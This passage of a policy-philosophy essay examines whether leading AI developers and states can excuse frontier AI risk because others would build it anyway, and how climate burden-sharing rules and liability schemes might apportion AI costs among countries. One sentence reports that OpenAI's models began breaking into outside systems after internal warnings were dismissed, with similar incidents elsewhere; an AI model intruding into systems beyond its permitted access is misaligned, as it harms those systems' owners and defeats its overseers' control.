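Unlike a company, which has no power over its competitors, a government has power over the companies under its own laws. Anthropic might argue that OpenAI would lead if Anthropic stopped, but the American government could slow both, so it can make that argument only about foreign developers. China is the only other country with many developers near the frontier. The premise that somebody will build advanced AI anyway therefore depends mostly on the United States and China each expecting the other to continue, which is also each country's main reason for continuing.

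They could in principle remove that reason together. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose an agreement, led by the United States and China, that would limit the scale of AI training and restrict dangerous research, with checks on compliance because the two countries don't trust each other. Such an agreement may be unlikely, but a government that refuses to discuss one can't treat its rival's progress as beyond its influence, because its refusal is part of why the rival keeps building.

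Biological weapons provide some evidence about what happens when a leading state stops first. The United States gave up its offensive programme in 1969, which probably helped to produce the 1972 treaty banning such weapons. More than 180 states have since joined the treaty, but the Soviet Union, the most important rival, signed it and secretly expanded its own programme. Supporters and opponents of an AI slowdown can both cite this case, though it seems to show that a slowdown without inspections would be risky.

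### Glover on acts that make no difference

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examines excuses of this kind in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). In one case, a scientist offered a job developing chemical and biological weapons reasons that somebody else will take it otherwise. Glover judges acts largely by their results, so he can't simply dismiss the excuse, but he points out that people who use it often overlook side effects. Refusing the job may encourage others to refuse, and accepting it makes the work look more respectable.

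Glover also criticizes people who refuse to take part in something bad whatever the consequences, because they may be putting their own moral purity before other people's welfare. This supports the stewardship argument up to a point. If a careful company really would leave frontier AI development to reckless ones by withdrawing, its founders would have little reason to be proud of doing so.

Glover's best-known example concerns a different excuse, that one's own part is too small to matter. A hundred armed bandits each steal one villager's lunch, a bowl of a hundred beans. The next week, each bandit instead takes one bean from every bowl. No bandit makes a difference that any villager can notice, but the villagers go just as hungry. Glover concludes that each bandit is still responsible for a share of the harm. The United States and China are too big to use this excuse. It is more tempting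 for countries such as Britain or South Korea, whose developers account for a small part of AI development, but Glover's example is a good reason to reject it.

### Are the leaders more careful?

Even if someone else would take the lead, the argument fails unless they would be more dangerous than the current leader. Some coal exporters say that their coal burns more cleanly than their rivals' coal, and a laboratory can check that, but it is much harder to measure how careful a state is with AI.

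The Future of Life Institute, an organisation that campaigns on AI risk, graded seven developers on safety in July 2025. Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI with a C and Google DeepMind with a C−. Two other American companies, xAI and Meta, got Ds, and the two Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), failed. These grades support the American claim only weakly. They are more than a year old and depended a good deal on voluntary disclosures, which Chinese firms are less used to making. The American companies also did well only by comparison, since the highest grade was a C+.

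The American record since then has been uneven. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that OpenAI's executives dismissed internal warnings months before its models began breaking into outside systems. Amodei (2026) admits in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that similar but less severe incidents have happened at other AI companies, including Anthropic. The government's main response was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, a one-page voluntary pact signed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. It calls for outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Trump praised it as "tremendous self-policing".

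Chinese leaders say more about keeping AI under control than the White House does. Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, notes that Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" contrasts even with Xi's position. Since 2023 China has also required companies to pass a security assessment before offering a chatbot to the public. But the assessment largely covers political content, and China lets its developers publish the weights of near-frontier models. Speeches about human control are also weak evidence of what engineers at Moonshot or DeepSeek do.

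The best American companies are probably more careful than the best Chinese ones in testing and guarding their models. It is much less clear that the American government is more careful than the Chinese government, and the comparison between governments matters more in deciding what each country owes.

People who worry about a Chinese lead often worry about dangers other than accidents. Amodei, for example, fears authoritarian governments with powerful AI, which could be a serious danger even if their engineers tested every model perfectly. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". Bauschard asks how long such a lead would have to last, and how a slightly better model would lead to military domination when industry, energy and alliances also matter.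 If AI became powerful enough to outweigh those factors, there would be little reason to assume that the American government could still control it.

These dangers also affect countries differently. Americans might accept a slightly higher chance of losing control of AI in return for a much lower chance of Chinese dominance. Kenyans, whom nobody has consulted, would bear the same risk from a loss of control but might care less about whether the United States or China dominates. A lead could therefore be worth the risk for the United States but not for Kenya.

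### What a six-week delay changed

Anthropic recently provided a small test of what happens when one developer holds back. On 30 November 2026, it announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that Anthropic delayed it over safety and security concerns. No particular incident prompted the delay. Anthropic wanted to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment, or how reliably it does what its developers intend. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that Amodei could extend the delay if progress by January is unsatisfactory.

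The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, put the six-week delay into its model of AI progress. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that it pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks this estimate is slightly too low. That is about one day for every 14 to 21 days of delay, probably mainly because Anthropic continued its other research in the meantime.

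Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before it uses each new frontier model to help develop the next one, a different kind of restraint that appears to have more effect. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept this up while AI took over more and more AI research, that research would be fully automated about two weeks later than otherwise, and nearly all office work about four weeks later. Amodei wants a law requiring every frontier company to wait 60 to 90 days.

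| Measure | Estimated delay | Until | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2–3 days | dangerous capabilities | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for each new model | about 2 weeks | AI research is fully automated | Lifland |
| 60–90-day wait for each new model | about 2 months | AI research is fully automated | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for each new model | 37 days | superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
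| 60-day wait for each new model | 126 days | superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |

*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) bases its estimates on the AI Futures Project's model, so they are not independent support for that model. The paper attributes the limited effect of a wait to researchers continuing to work with the best AI model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the one being held back. The estimated delay is about a third of a year, while Amodei has written that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

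These estimates give limited support to the premise that somebody will build advanced AI anyway. They suggest that one company's restraint barely changes the date, but Anthropic delayed only one stage of work on one model and kept researching. The estimate is very weak evidence of what would happen if the company closed, and even weaker evidence of what would happen if the United States slowed down all its developers. The model behind it also forecasts dates, not risks. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its weights much harder to steal, the safety benefit could be far greater than that of a three-day delay alone.

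The estimate also weakens a argument developers often make against slowing down, which is that a less careful rival would overtake them. Amodei describes a lead of 6 to 12 months over Chinese developers. A company that lost a full six weeks to a delay would give up between 12% and 23% of that lead and still be ahead. If the real loss is nearer three days, the lead would barely shrink. The loss would be that small because most of the work continues during the delay, which unfortunately also means that the delay achieves little.

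On the stewardship argument, a larger lead is a reason to slow down, because the leader can give up some of it to work on safety without being overtaken. Trump instead treats leading "by a lot" as a reason to keep going at full speed. Lifland's group would go much further than the stewardship argument, and have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate a joint slowdown with China. It would resume development only if that failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without losing to China. The group thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead.

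### Can there be two stewards?

If the United States and China each say that the world is safest with their own developers in front, they can't both be right, and equal confidence gives outsiders no reason to trust either. One claim may have much better evidence behind it, but the leading country has to produce that evidence. Outsiders can't inspect most of what frontier companies do, so a country that wants credit for being careful would have to let somebody check.

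They could both be right about the more modest claim that the world is better off with them than without them. Suppose two rivals keep each other in check and together create a 10% risk, but either would create a 12% risk alone. Removing either would raise the risk, so each has a negative marginal contribution. As with overdetermination, this doesn't mean that nobody is responsible for the 10%.

A leader might also make everyone else go faster. Amodei accepts that a leading company can have more influence in improving the industry's practices, but also that being ahead accelerates the field. Whether the risk without A would be 12% or 7% depends on which effect is larger. There is some evidence for the good effect. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to hosting outside evaluators, and later that month the White House accord recommended similar steps to the whole industry. There is also fairly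 clear evidence for the bad effect, since companies now release new frontier models within weeks of one another. Companies find it easier to copy a rival's speed than its caution because speed brings in customers.

Another objection is that nobody appointed the steward. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, grants that Amodei is probably sincere, but notes that Anthropic is winning the race and that Amodei's proposals all benefit the company. Karpf thinks evaluators who depend on a company's goodwill will end up like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop the fraud at Enron. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, told the conference in Shanghai that a handful of countries or companies can't govern AI and that every nation needs a say (*AI must be shaped by 'all of humanity'*, Global Issues, 2026).

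Leading AI developers should be able to justify the danger they impose on strangers, even if they don't need anyone's permission to try to make AI safer. A neighbour can put out a fire without being asked, but if he knocks down a stranger's wall to reach it, he should at least be able to explain why. The developers are exposing strangers to a far greater danger and earning a great deal of money from it. Since Karpf wrote, Amodei has called for laws that would let the American government block dangerous training and releases. His proposal answers much of the complaint about self-regulation, but only for Americans, because Kenyans, for example, can't vote for Congress.

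In *AI for the common good* (2026), published in the Chinese state magazine Beijing Review, the sociologist Edemilson Paraná suggests judging leadership in AI partly by what it contributes to shared safety and to other countries' ability to shape the technology. By that standard, China's training places and the safety methods that American companies publish both count as contributions, but neither country has given outsiders much say over what its developers build.

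### Safety work as an offset

Leading developers do a lot of safety research, and their governments could ask for credit for it, as an airline does for planting trees. Good work doesn't excuse every harm. A doctor who has saved a hundred patients is still not allowed to poison one. The case for offsetting is stronger for AI safety work, because a catastrophe would threaten everyone at once, so the people a country endangers are the same people it protects. If its developers add three percentage points to the risk and their published methods take two points off the risk from other developers, everyone's risk rises by only one point.

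Work that makes a developer's own model safer, however, already lowers the risk that the developer creates, so also counting it as a credit would count it twice. Similarly, a factory that fits a filter is responsible for less pollution, but it can't also charge its neighbours for the filter.

Safety research can also add to the danger. Researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback partly to make AI systems follow people's wishes. It then helped turn language models into popular products such as ChatGPT, which brought much more money and competition into the industry. Blaming the researchers for all of that would be unreasonable, but any assessment of credit for safety research has to include these effects.

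A carbon offset achieves nothing if the trees it paid for would have grown anyway, so buyers ask whether they would have. The same test raises a problem for the stewardship argument, because a developer that discounts the danger of its models on the grounds that somebody else would have built them can't also take full credit for safety research that somebody else might have done.

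## What each cost-sharing rule would ask of countries

Even if governments agreed on how much risk each country's developers add and how much credit its safety research earns, they would still have to decide whether the countries that add the most risk should pay the most, which is premise (4) of the argument from contribution. The costs include testing and guarding frontier models, protecting hospitals and power grids in other countries, and whatever people lose when a developer delays a useful model. The polluter-pays, beneficiary-pays and ability-to-pay rules would each divide these costs differently. Philosophers developed the arguments for and against these rules with climate change in mind, and few people have applied them to AI.

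### Polluter pays

McLaughlin (2019), in *Climate Change Burden Sharing*, distinguishes two reasons for charging big emitters. They may owe money because their emissions harm people, or because they used more than their fair share of the planet's limited capacity to absorb carbon safely. McLaughlin thinks the first reason is weaker, because a country's share of emissions need not match its share of the damage. A tonne of emissions may do no harm without countless others, and how much harm it does depends partly on how well protected its victims are.

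The appeal to harm fits AI better than carbon emissions in one respect, since a single frontier model might cause a catastrophe by itself. The appeal to fair shares is harder to apply to AI, because it would require a risk budget like the carbon budget. Suppose governments decided to tolerate a yearly chance of catastrophe of 1 in 10,000 and gave everyone alive an equal share. Americans are about 4% of the world's population, so American developers would be allowed to create a yearly risk of 4 in a million. If they already created the whole 1 in 10,000, they would be using 25 times their share, and no other country could build a frontier model without breaking the limit. But nobody can convert such a limit into a number of chips or models, as scientists convert a temperature limit into tonnes of carbon. Many people would also deny that anyone is entitled to a share in a risk of killing everyone.

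To bill countries under polluter pays, governments would need to know how much each country contributed to the risk and whether its government could have reduced that contribution. The evidence supports a rough ranking, which is enough to put countries into bands but not to set exact bills. For exact bills, governments would have to charge by something they can count, such as compute. A country could then owe more because its companies bought chips for safety tests. This seems the most serious objection to polluter pays for AI, because a charge that discourages testing could increase the danger.

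The usual moral objections to the polluter-pays rule are much weaker for AI than for Victorian coal. The people building frontier models are alive and have had plenty of warning. McLaughlin notes that the rule could make a poor country pay for its past emissions, but a country whose companies can afford to train frontier models is rarely too poor to contribute. However, the measurements needed to apply the rule are far worse for AI than for carbon.

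### Beneficiary pays

A government that wanted to charge AI's beneficiaries could start with company profits and export earnings, which appear in accounts and trade records. By these measures, the United States and China would be major beneficiaries, and so would Taiwan, whose developers add little risk but whose chip industry earns a great deal. Users' gains are much harder to measure. Nobody knows what a free chatbot is worth to a Kenyan farmer, or how much of a new drug's value came from a frontier model rather than an older one.

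McLaughlin describes an objection to the beneficiary-pays rule by the philosopher Darrel Moellendorf. If a woman looks after her house so well that the one next door rises in value, its owner hardly owes her part of the gain. Defenders of the rule usually reply that only people who gain from an injustice have to pay. Governments that restricted the rule in this way would have to show that building frontier models is unjust, but the leading states deny that their companies wrong anyone by doing so. As with polluter pays, governments would then be arguing about fault, which beneficiary pays was supposed to avoid.

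The rule could also charge the wrong people. A hospital in Nairobi that uses AI to read X-rays benefits from the industry but adds almost nothing to the risk of catastrophe, and its patients would end up paying. A charge on profits from frontier models and the chips that run them would avoid this. It would fall on companies that chose to enter the business, rather than on patients who may never learn that AI helped design their medicine.

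### Ability to pay

Governments already have most of the information they would need to divide costs by ability to pay, but they would have to choose a measure of wealth. At market exchange rates, the United States produces about 26% of the world's output and China about 17%, but China's economy is larger after adjusting for its lower prices. Moellendorf prefers the UN's Human Development Index, which also counts health and schooling. Norway ranks far above China on that index, as it does on income per person.

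Moellendorf defends ability to pay by arguing that everybody gains from preventing climate change, so the effort is a form of cooperation, and people should judge its terms by how they affect the worst-off. This reasoning applies easily to AI, since everybody also gains from avoiding a catastrophe.

However, the rule gives the countries that create the danger little reason to reduce it. If governments divided costs by output at market exchange rates, countries other than the United States and China would pay 57%, although they have only about 18% of the world's AI compute. If American developers took more risks and other countries had to spend an extra 10 billion dollars on defences, Americans would pay only 2.6 billion of it. This objection is stronger for AI than for past carbon emissions, because governments can still change how AI companies behave, while nobody can undo those emissions.

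Some climate schemes combine the rules. Greenhouse development rights, which McLaughlin describes, originally weighted ability to pay at 60% and responsibility at 40%. If governments applied those weights using shares of economic output for ability to pay and, for lack of a better measure of contribution, shares of compute for responsibility, the United States would pay about 44% of the cost, China 14% and everyone else just over 41%.

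Caney would instead charge polluters first and use ability to pay only for what remains, such as the emissions of people who are dead or could not have known better. Little AI risk would remain for those reasons, but some would remain for other reasons, such as when nobody can identify who made an altered model. Ability to pay seems a sensible rule for that remaining risk.

### Can wealth stand in for responsibility?

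McLaughlin argues, surprisingly, that ability to pay tracks historical responsibility for carbon better than the usual form of polluter pays does. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Big emitters owe money because they used more than their fair share of the planet's capacity to absorb carbon.
2. A country's fair share at any time depended on what else it had, what other countries had, and how easily it could get energy in other ways.
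3. Nobody can now reconstruct all of that for a year such as 1900.
4. Richer countries had smaller fair shares, because they were better off in other ways and could more easily afford alternatives. They were therefore more likely to exceed their shares.
5. Wealth is therefore a usable, if imperfect, sign of who used too much.

McLaughlin adjusts for changes in countries' wealth. A country that became rich only recently, as China did, may pay less than its wealth suggests, and one that recently became poorer should pay more. Wealth would also be a misleading guide to what "Green Utopia", an imaginary country that became rich on clean energy, should pay. McLaughlin sets this case aside because no such country exists.

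Many rich countries are Green Utopias with respect to AI. Norway and Japan, for example, train almost no frontier models, while China trains many and has a much lower income per head. Building a frontier model takes a lot of money, but most rich countries have no developer that builds one. McLaughlin's argument also depends on the relevant history being lost, whereas the developers creating AI risk are working now. Their contribution to the risk is hard to measure, but governments can at least inspect them, which is no longer possible for those who were emitting carbon in Lancashire in 1900.

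McLaughlin warns that the argument reflects features specific to climate change, and that in other cases a country's share in causing a problem may be a better guide to its wrongdoing. AI seems to be one of those cases. Norway's wealth may be a good reason for it to contribute, but it isn't evidence that Norway helped create the danger.

### What the rules mean for five kinds of country

The table applies the rules to the United States, China and three other kinds of country, with an example of each.

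| Country | Polluter pays | Beneficiary pays | Ability to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Probably the most | Probably the most, because its companies earn so much from AI | About a quarter of the total |
| China | A lot, and perhaps the most if its open-weight models are especially dangerous | A lot | About a sixth of the total by output, but much less by income per head |
| Chip-making economy (Taiwan) | Little, unless selling chips counts as contributing | A lot for its size | A small part of the total, but a lot per person |
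| Host of foreign data centres (Malaysia) | Something, if it fails to supervise them | Some of its rents, taxes and wages from the data centres | A moderate amount |
| Poor country with no frontier models (Kenya) | Almost nothing | Little, but more as its people use AI more | Almost nothing |

All three rules put the United States at or near the top and Kenya at the bottom. Governments could therefore ask the United States for a large contribution and exempt Kenya without deciding which rule is right. The rules differ most for rich countries that build few models. Norway, for example, would owe almost nothing under polluter pays but a substantial amount under ability to pay.

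Premise (4) holds for AI in a modest form. The United States and China owe more because they create more of the risk, and they could create less if they had to pay for it. But the three rules don't show that they should pay in exact proportion to the risk they create.

### Who wants climate-style differentiation for AI

Before governments met in Geneva in July 2026 for the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, two coalitions of campaign groups from poorer countries called on them to apply common but differentiated responsibilities (CBDR) to AI. The coalitions were the Global Digital Justice Forum, which has 45 member organisations, and the Global South Alliance, which has 26, according to CADE's *The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance* (2026).

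Their reasons, given in CIPESA's *Joint Statement* (2026), concern wealth and power rather than catastrophe. They object that trade, tax and intellectual-property rules move wealth from poorer countries to richer ones, while poorer countries supply AI companies with cheap labour, minerals, land and water. They want international commitments to pay for AI infrastructure that poorer countries run themselves.

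In its own submission, *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), the Global Digital Justice Forum similarly based CBDR on solidarity and on redress for what it calls extractivism. It also asked for binding safety standards and compulsory risk assessments, but did not connect them to CBDR. The coalitions hold richer countries responsible for the harm of exploitation, so a country could owe a great deal without adding to the risk of catastrophe.

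The proposal closest to the argument from contribution is in *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025), a report for the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing. The report cites the climate convention as a precedent and would base each country's duties on its level of development, its technological capacity and the state of its governance. It would also make the leading developers responsible for assessing and managing the risks of frontier models.

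None of the criteria for countries measures how much danger a country has created. Technological capacity comes closest, but a country can have the capacity to build frontier models and choose not to. It is also unclear what the criteria would require of China, which counts as a developing country in climate talks but is home to several of the leading AI developers.

At the Geneva meeting, Uruguay spoke for the Group of 77 and China (2026), the main bloc of developing countries at the UN. It called AI "first and foremost, a development issue" and asked for technology, training and voluntary financing. It did not mention CBDR or ask who had created the danger. China's presence in the bloc probably makes that question awkward to raise.

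The South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, made stronger demands for similar reasons. Its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) asked for a Global Fund on AI and compulsory technology transfer because most developing countries can't build or govern AI by themselves.

Nobody in this group claims money on the grounds that another country created the risk of catastrophe. Governments could therefore meet most of the group's demands by paying for data centres and training in poorer countries, without placing new limits on frontier developers. NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) suggests avoiding this with a single framework for both evaluating frontier models and making access to AI fairer. Poorer countries could then make their support for one part depend on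 progress on the other.

### Making safety everybody's job

The South Centre also called AI governance a "shared responsibility of the entire international community". It meant that every country should have a say, which doesn't imply that every country should share the cost. The two claims are easy to confuse, and Blomquist and colleagues worry about a similar confusion when people call AI safety a global public good.

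A stable climate and a world without an AI catastrophe are both what economists call public goods, because nobody can keep others from enjoying them and one person's enjoyment leaves no less for anyone else. Countries tend to spend too little on public goods because each hopes to benefit from what the others spend, which is a good argument for cooperation.

Blomquist and colleagues see a drawback in treating AI safety as something that all countries must supply together. They say people now quite reasonably see it as a job for the leading developers and states, which gives those developers and states a clear moral reason to act. If the job belongs to every country, the leaders may find it easier to point to what others have failed to do. Blomquist and colleagues also cite critics who complain that treaties about public goods can impose the same duties on all countries, even though some contributed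 more to the problem than others.

Their paper describes three ways of supplying a public good:

- **Adding up efforts.** Many countries have to contribute, for instance to common testing standards.
- **Strengthening the weakest link.** One country with lax rules can endanger everyone, because developers can move there.
- **Finding one solution.** A single laboratory might discover a reliable way to prove that a model is safe, and everyone else could then use it.

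These help to decide who should act, but not who should pay. If Kenya's regulators are the weakest link, they need training, but the countries whose models they will have to inspect could pay for it. A laboratory in California may have the best chance of finding a way to prove that models are safe, but that is no reason for Kenyans to help pay for the research.

The warning seems right about how governments are likely to use the phrase, but the idea of a public good doesn't require countries to pay equally. The climate is the standard example of a global public good, and governments adopted CBDR for it. Ó hÉigeartaigh is an author of both this paper and the World Internet Conference report, and the two are compatible as long as differentiated duties include strict ones for the leaders.

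### Collecting money from companies

Several American proposals would make AI companies pay for the harm they cause, without deciding what any country owes. In Tech Policy Press, the legal scholar Kevin Frazier proposes an AI superfund modelled on Vermont's climate law. That law charges companies responsible for more than a billion tonnes of greenhouse gases over about twenty years, and the state spends the money on repairs and protection. Under an AI superfund, developers might pay part of the public cost of recovering from a wave of cyberattacks, and companies that replaced workers with AI too hastily might pay for retraining.

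Frazier thinks dividing the costs may be easier than it looks, because a few companies make most of the leading models and some of their products have over 100 million monthly users. But a popular model is not necessarily dangerous. Frazier acknowledges that the scheme depends on a fair and accurate way to set each company's share, and that companies might challenge such a law for punishing conduct that was legal at the time.

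The superfund would do nothing for victims abroad, because each state would recover only its own costs. Kenya could pass a similar law, but might struggle to collect from companies with few assets there. It could threaten to ban their products, though that would probably hurt Kenyans more than the companies.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, a model bill for American states, would go further by making frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophes. These include events that cause at least 100 deaths, at least 500 serious injuries or illnesses, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Victims could claim their whole loss from any frontier developer that helped to make the model, and the developers would then divide it among themselves according to how much each had contributed. A developer could be liable even for a model that someone else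 distilled from its own, unless its part was too remote. The bill exempts users, cloud companies and businesses that only deploy the model.

In the earlier example, a company in country A published a model's weights, a company in B removed its refusals, and criminals used rented chips in C to attack power stations in D. Under this bill, A's company could be liable for the whole loss if the attack was reasonably foreseeable, happened within five years of the release and did enough damage to property. B's company would not be liable unless it also counted as a frontier developer, which requires a training run of more than 10²⁶ calculations. The data centre in C would not be liable either. The bill therefore comes close to making the originator liable for the whole loss, and it has the same advantages and the same unfairness as that rule.

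Victims abroad might be able to sue under this bill, since it would let anyone who suffers catastrophic harm sue as long as the model was on sale in the state. But American courts usually assume that a law does not cover events abroad unless legislators clearly intended it to, and they can dismiss a case that would be easier to hear in another country. The bill also counts damage to critical infrastructure as a catastrophe only if the infrastructure is American, so a blackout in Kenya would have to meet one of the bill's other tests for a catastrophe. Kenyans who won a case against a Chinese developer would still need a way to collect the money.

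Many catastrophes would cost more than any one company could pay. In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, Friedman (2025) notes that Covid cost the United States an estimated 16 trillion dollars. Friedman proposes that the other frontier companies cover whatever the responsible company can't, much as American insurers cover the debts of an insurer that fails. Each company's share would depend on how risky it is.

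Suppose one company causes 500 billion dollars of damage and can pay only 200 billion. If the other three frontier companies have risk scores of 5, 3 and 2, they would cover the remaining 300 billion by paying 150, 90 and 60 billion dollars. Each would then have a reason to watch its competitors and share safety methods with them. A company might take more risks if it expected others to pay, so Friedman suggests making it use up its own money first, or treating the others' payments as loans.

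This applies the argument from contribution to companies, and it has the same problem of how to measure contributions. Friedman suggests estimating riskiness from a company's compute, model size and AI revenue, so a company that bought more chips for safety testing might again pay more.

The scheme divides damages that a court has already awarded, so victims abroad would benefit only if they first won a case against the responsible company. Chinese developers would presumably stay outside an American scheme, so it would do little for anyone they harmed.

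Under all three proposals, payment comes only after somebody has suffered harm, although the prospect of paying might make companies more careful. To fund precautions before any harm occurs, the United States and China could each tax its frontier developers and put part of the money into an international fund. The fund proposed by the South Centre could receive this money, but the Centre wants that fund to pay for AI infrastructure, so governments would have to agree to spend some of the money on protection.

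### When safety rules cost other countries

Safety measures can also impose costs on countries that did little to create the danger. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh complain that developing countries already bear heavy costs to comply with rules they hardly influence. They cite a UN report which found that only 7 of the UN's 193 members had taken part in all of seven major AI governance initiatives, and 118 in none. Blomquist and colleagues compare poorer countries' fear that safety rules will slow their access to AI with their earlier fear that emissions limits would hold back their industries. Does a country that bears these costs have a stronger claim to compensation if the country imposing the rules also created the danger?

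A country may have no claim to compensation if it loses only access to another country's product. Suppose an American company holds back a new model for 90 days to test it, and hospitals in Kenya and Norway have to wait. Neither country had a right to the model, and the company could have decided never to build it. Similarly, a drug company that delays a medicine for more trials doesn't normally owe damages to people who hoped to buy it.

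Limits on what a country does itself are different. Suppose a treaty bars countries that haven't yet trained frontier models from doing so, because existing models already pose as much danger as governments will accept. Kenya would then lose a freedom because the United States had already used it. McLaughlin describes the same complaint about carbon, that some countries grew rich by overusing a resource and the resulting threat now limits everyone else's use of it.

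American export controls already restrict some countries. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, the November 2026 rule on rented computing power also requires licences for chips going to Malaysia and Brazil, with an exception for many American-owned operations. Those countries may lose some data centres as a result. The United States justified the rule on grounds of its own security, so Malaysia could ask for compensation without settling who created the risk of a global catastrophe.

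A country that creates a danger has a reason to pay for the losses it causes other countries, even if they are not in need. Suppose a virus that nobody created forces laboratories everywhere to close for a month, costing Kenya and Norway 100 million dollars each. Kenya can ask richer countries for help because it is poor, but Norway has little reason to expect any. Now suppose the laboratories have to close because an American company carelessly released a model that can help people make such a virus. Both countries then have a claim against the United States because the danger was created there, and Kenya can still appeal to its poverty as well.

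The United States might reply that closing the laboratories protects Kenyans as well. This reply is weak because an American company created the danger. The man in Thomson's example who clears his logs off the road can't charge other drivers for making it safe. It would be more reasonable to reduce Kenya's claim by what it has gained from American AI in other ways, such as better medicines. That would reduce the claims of countries that use a lot of AI more than those that use little.

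Even a strong claim to compensation would not entitle Kenya to ignore a limit that the world needs. McLaughlin would let a country pay less towards preventing climate change only if others made up the difference, and the same condition makes sense for exemptions from AI safety rules. Kenya could remain free to use older models, which add little risk, and accept limits on other models in return for cheap computing power or access to well-tested models. The Group of 77 and China requested something close to this in Geneva, but they asked for voluntary financing. A country that is paying for a danger others created could reasonably demand some of that money as compensation.
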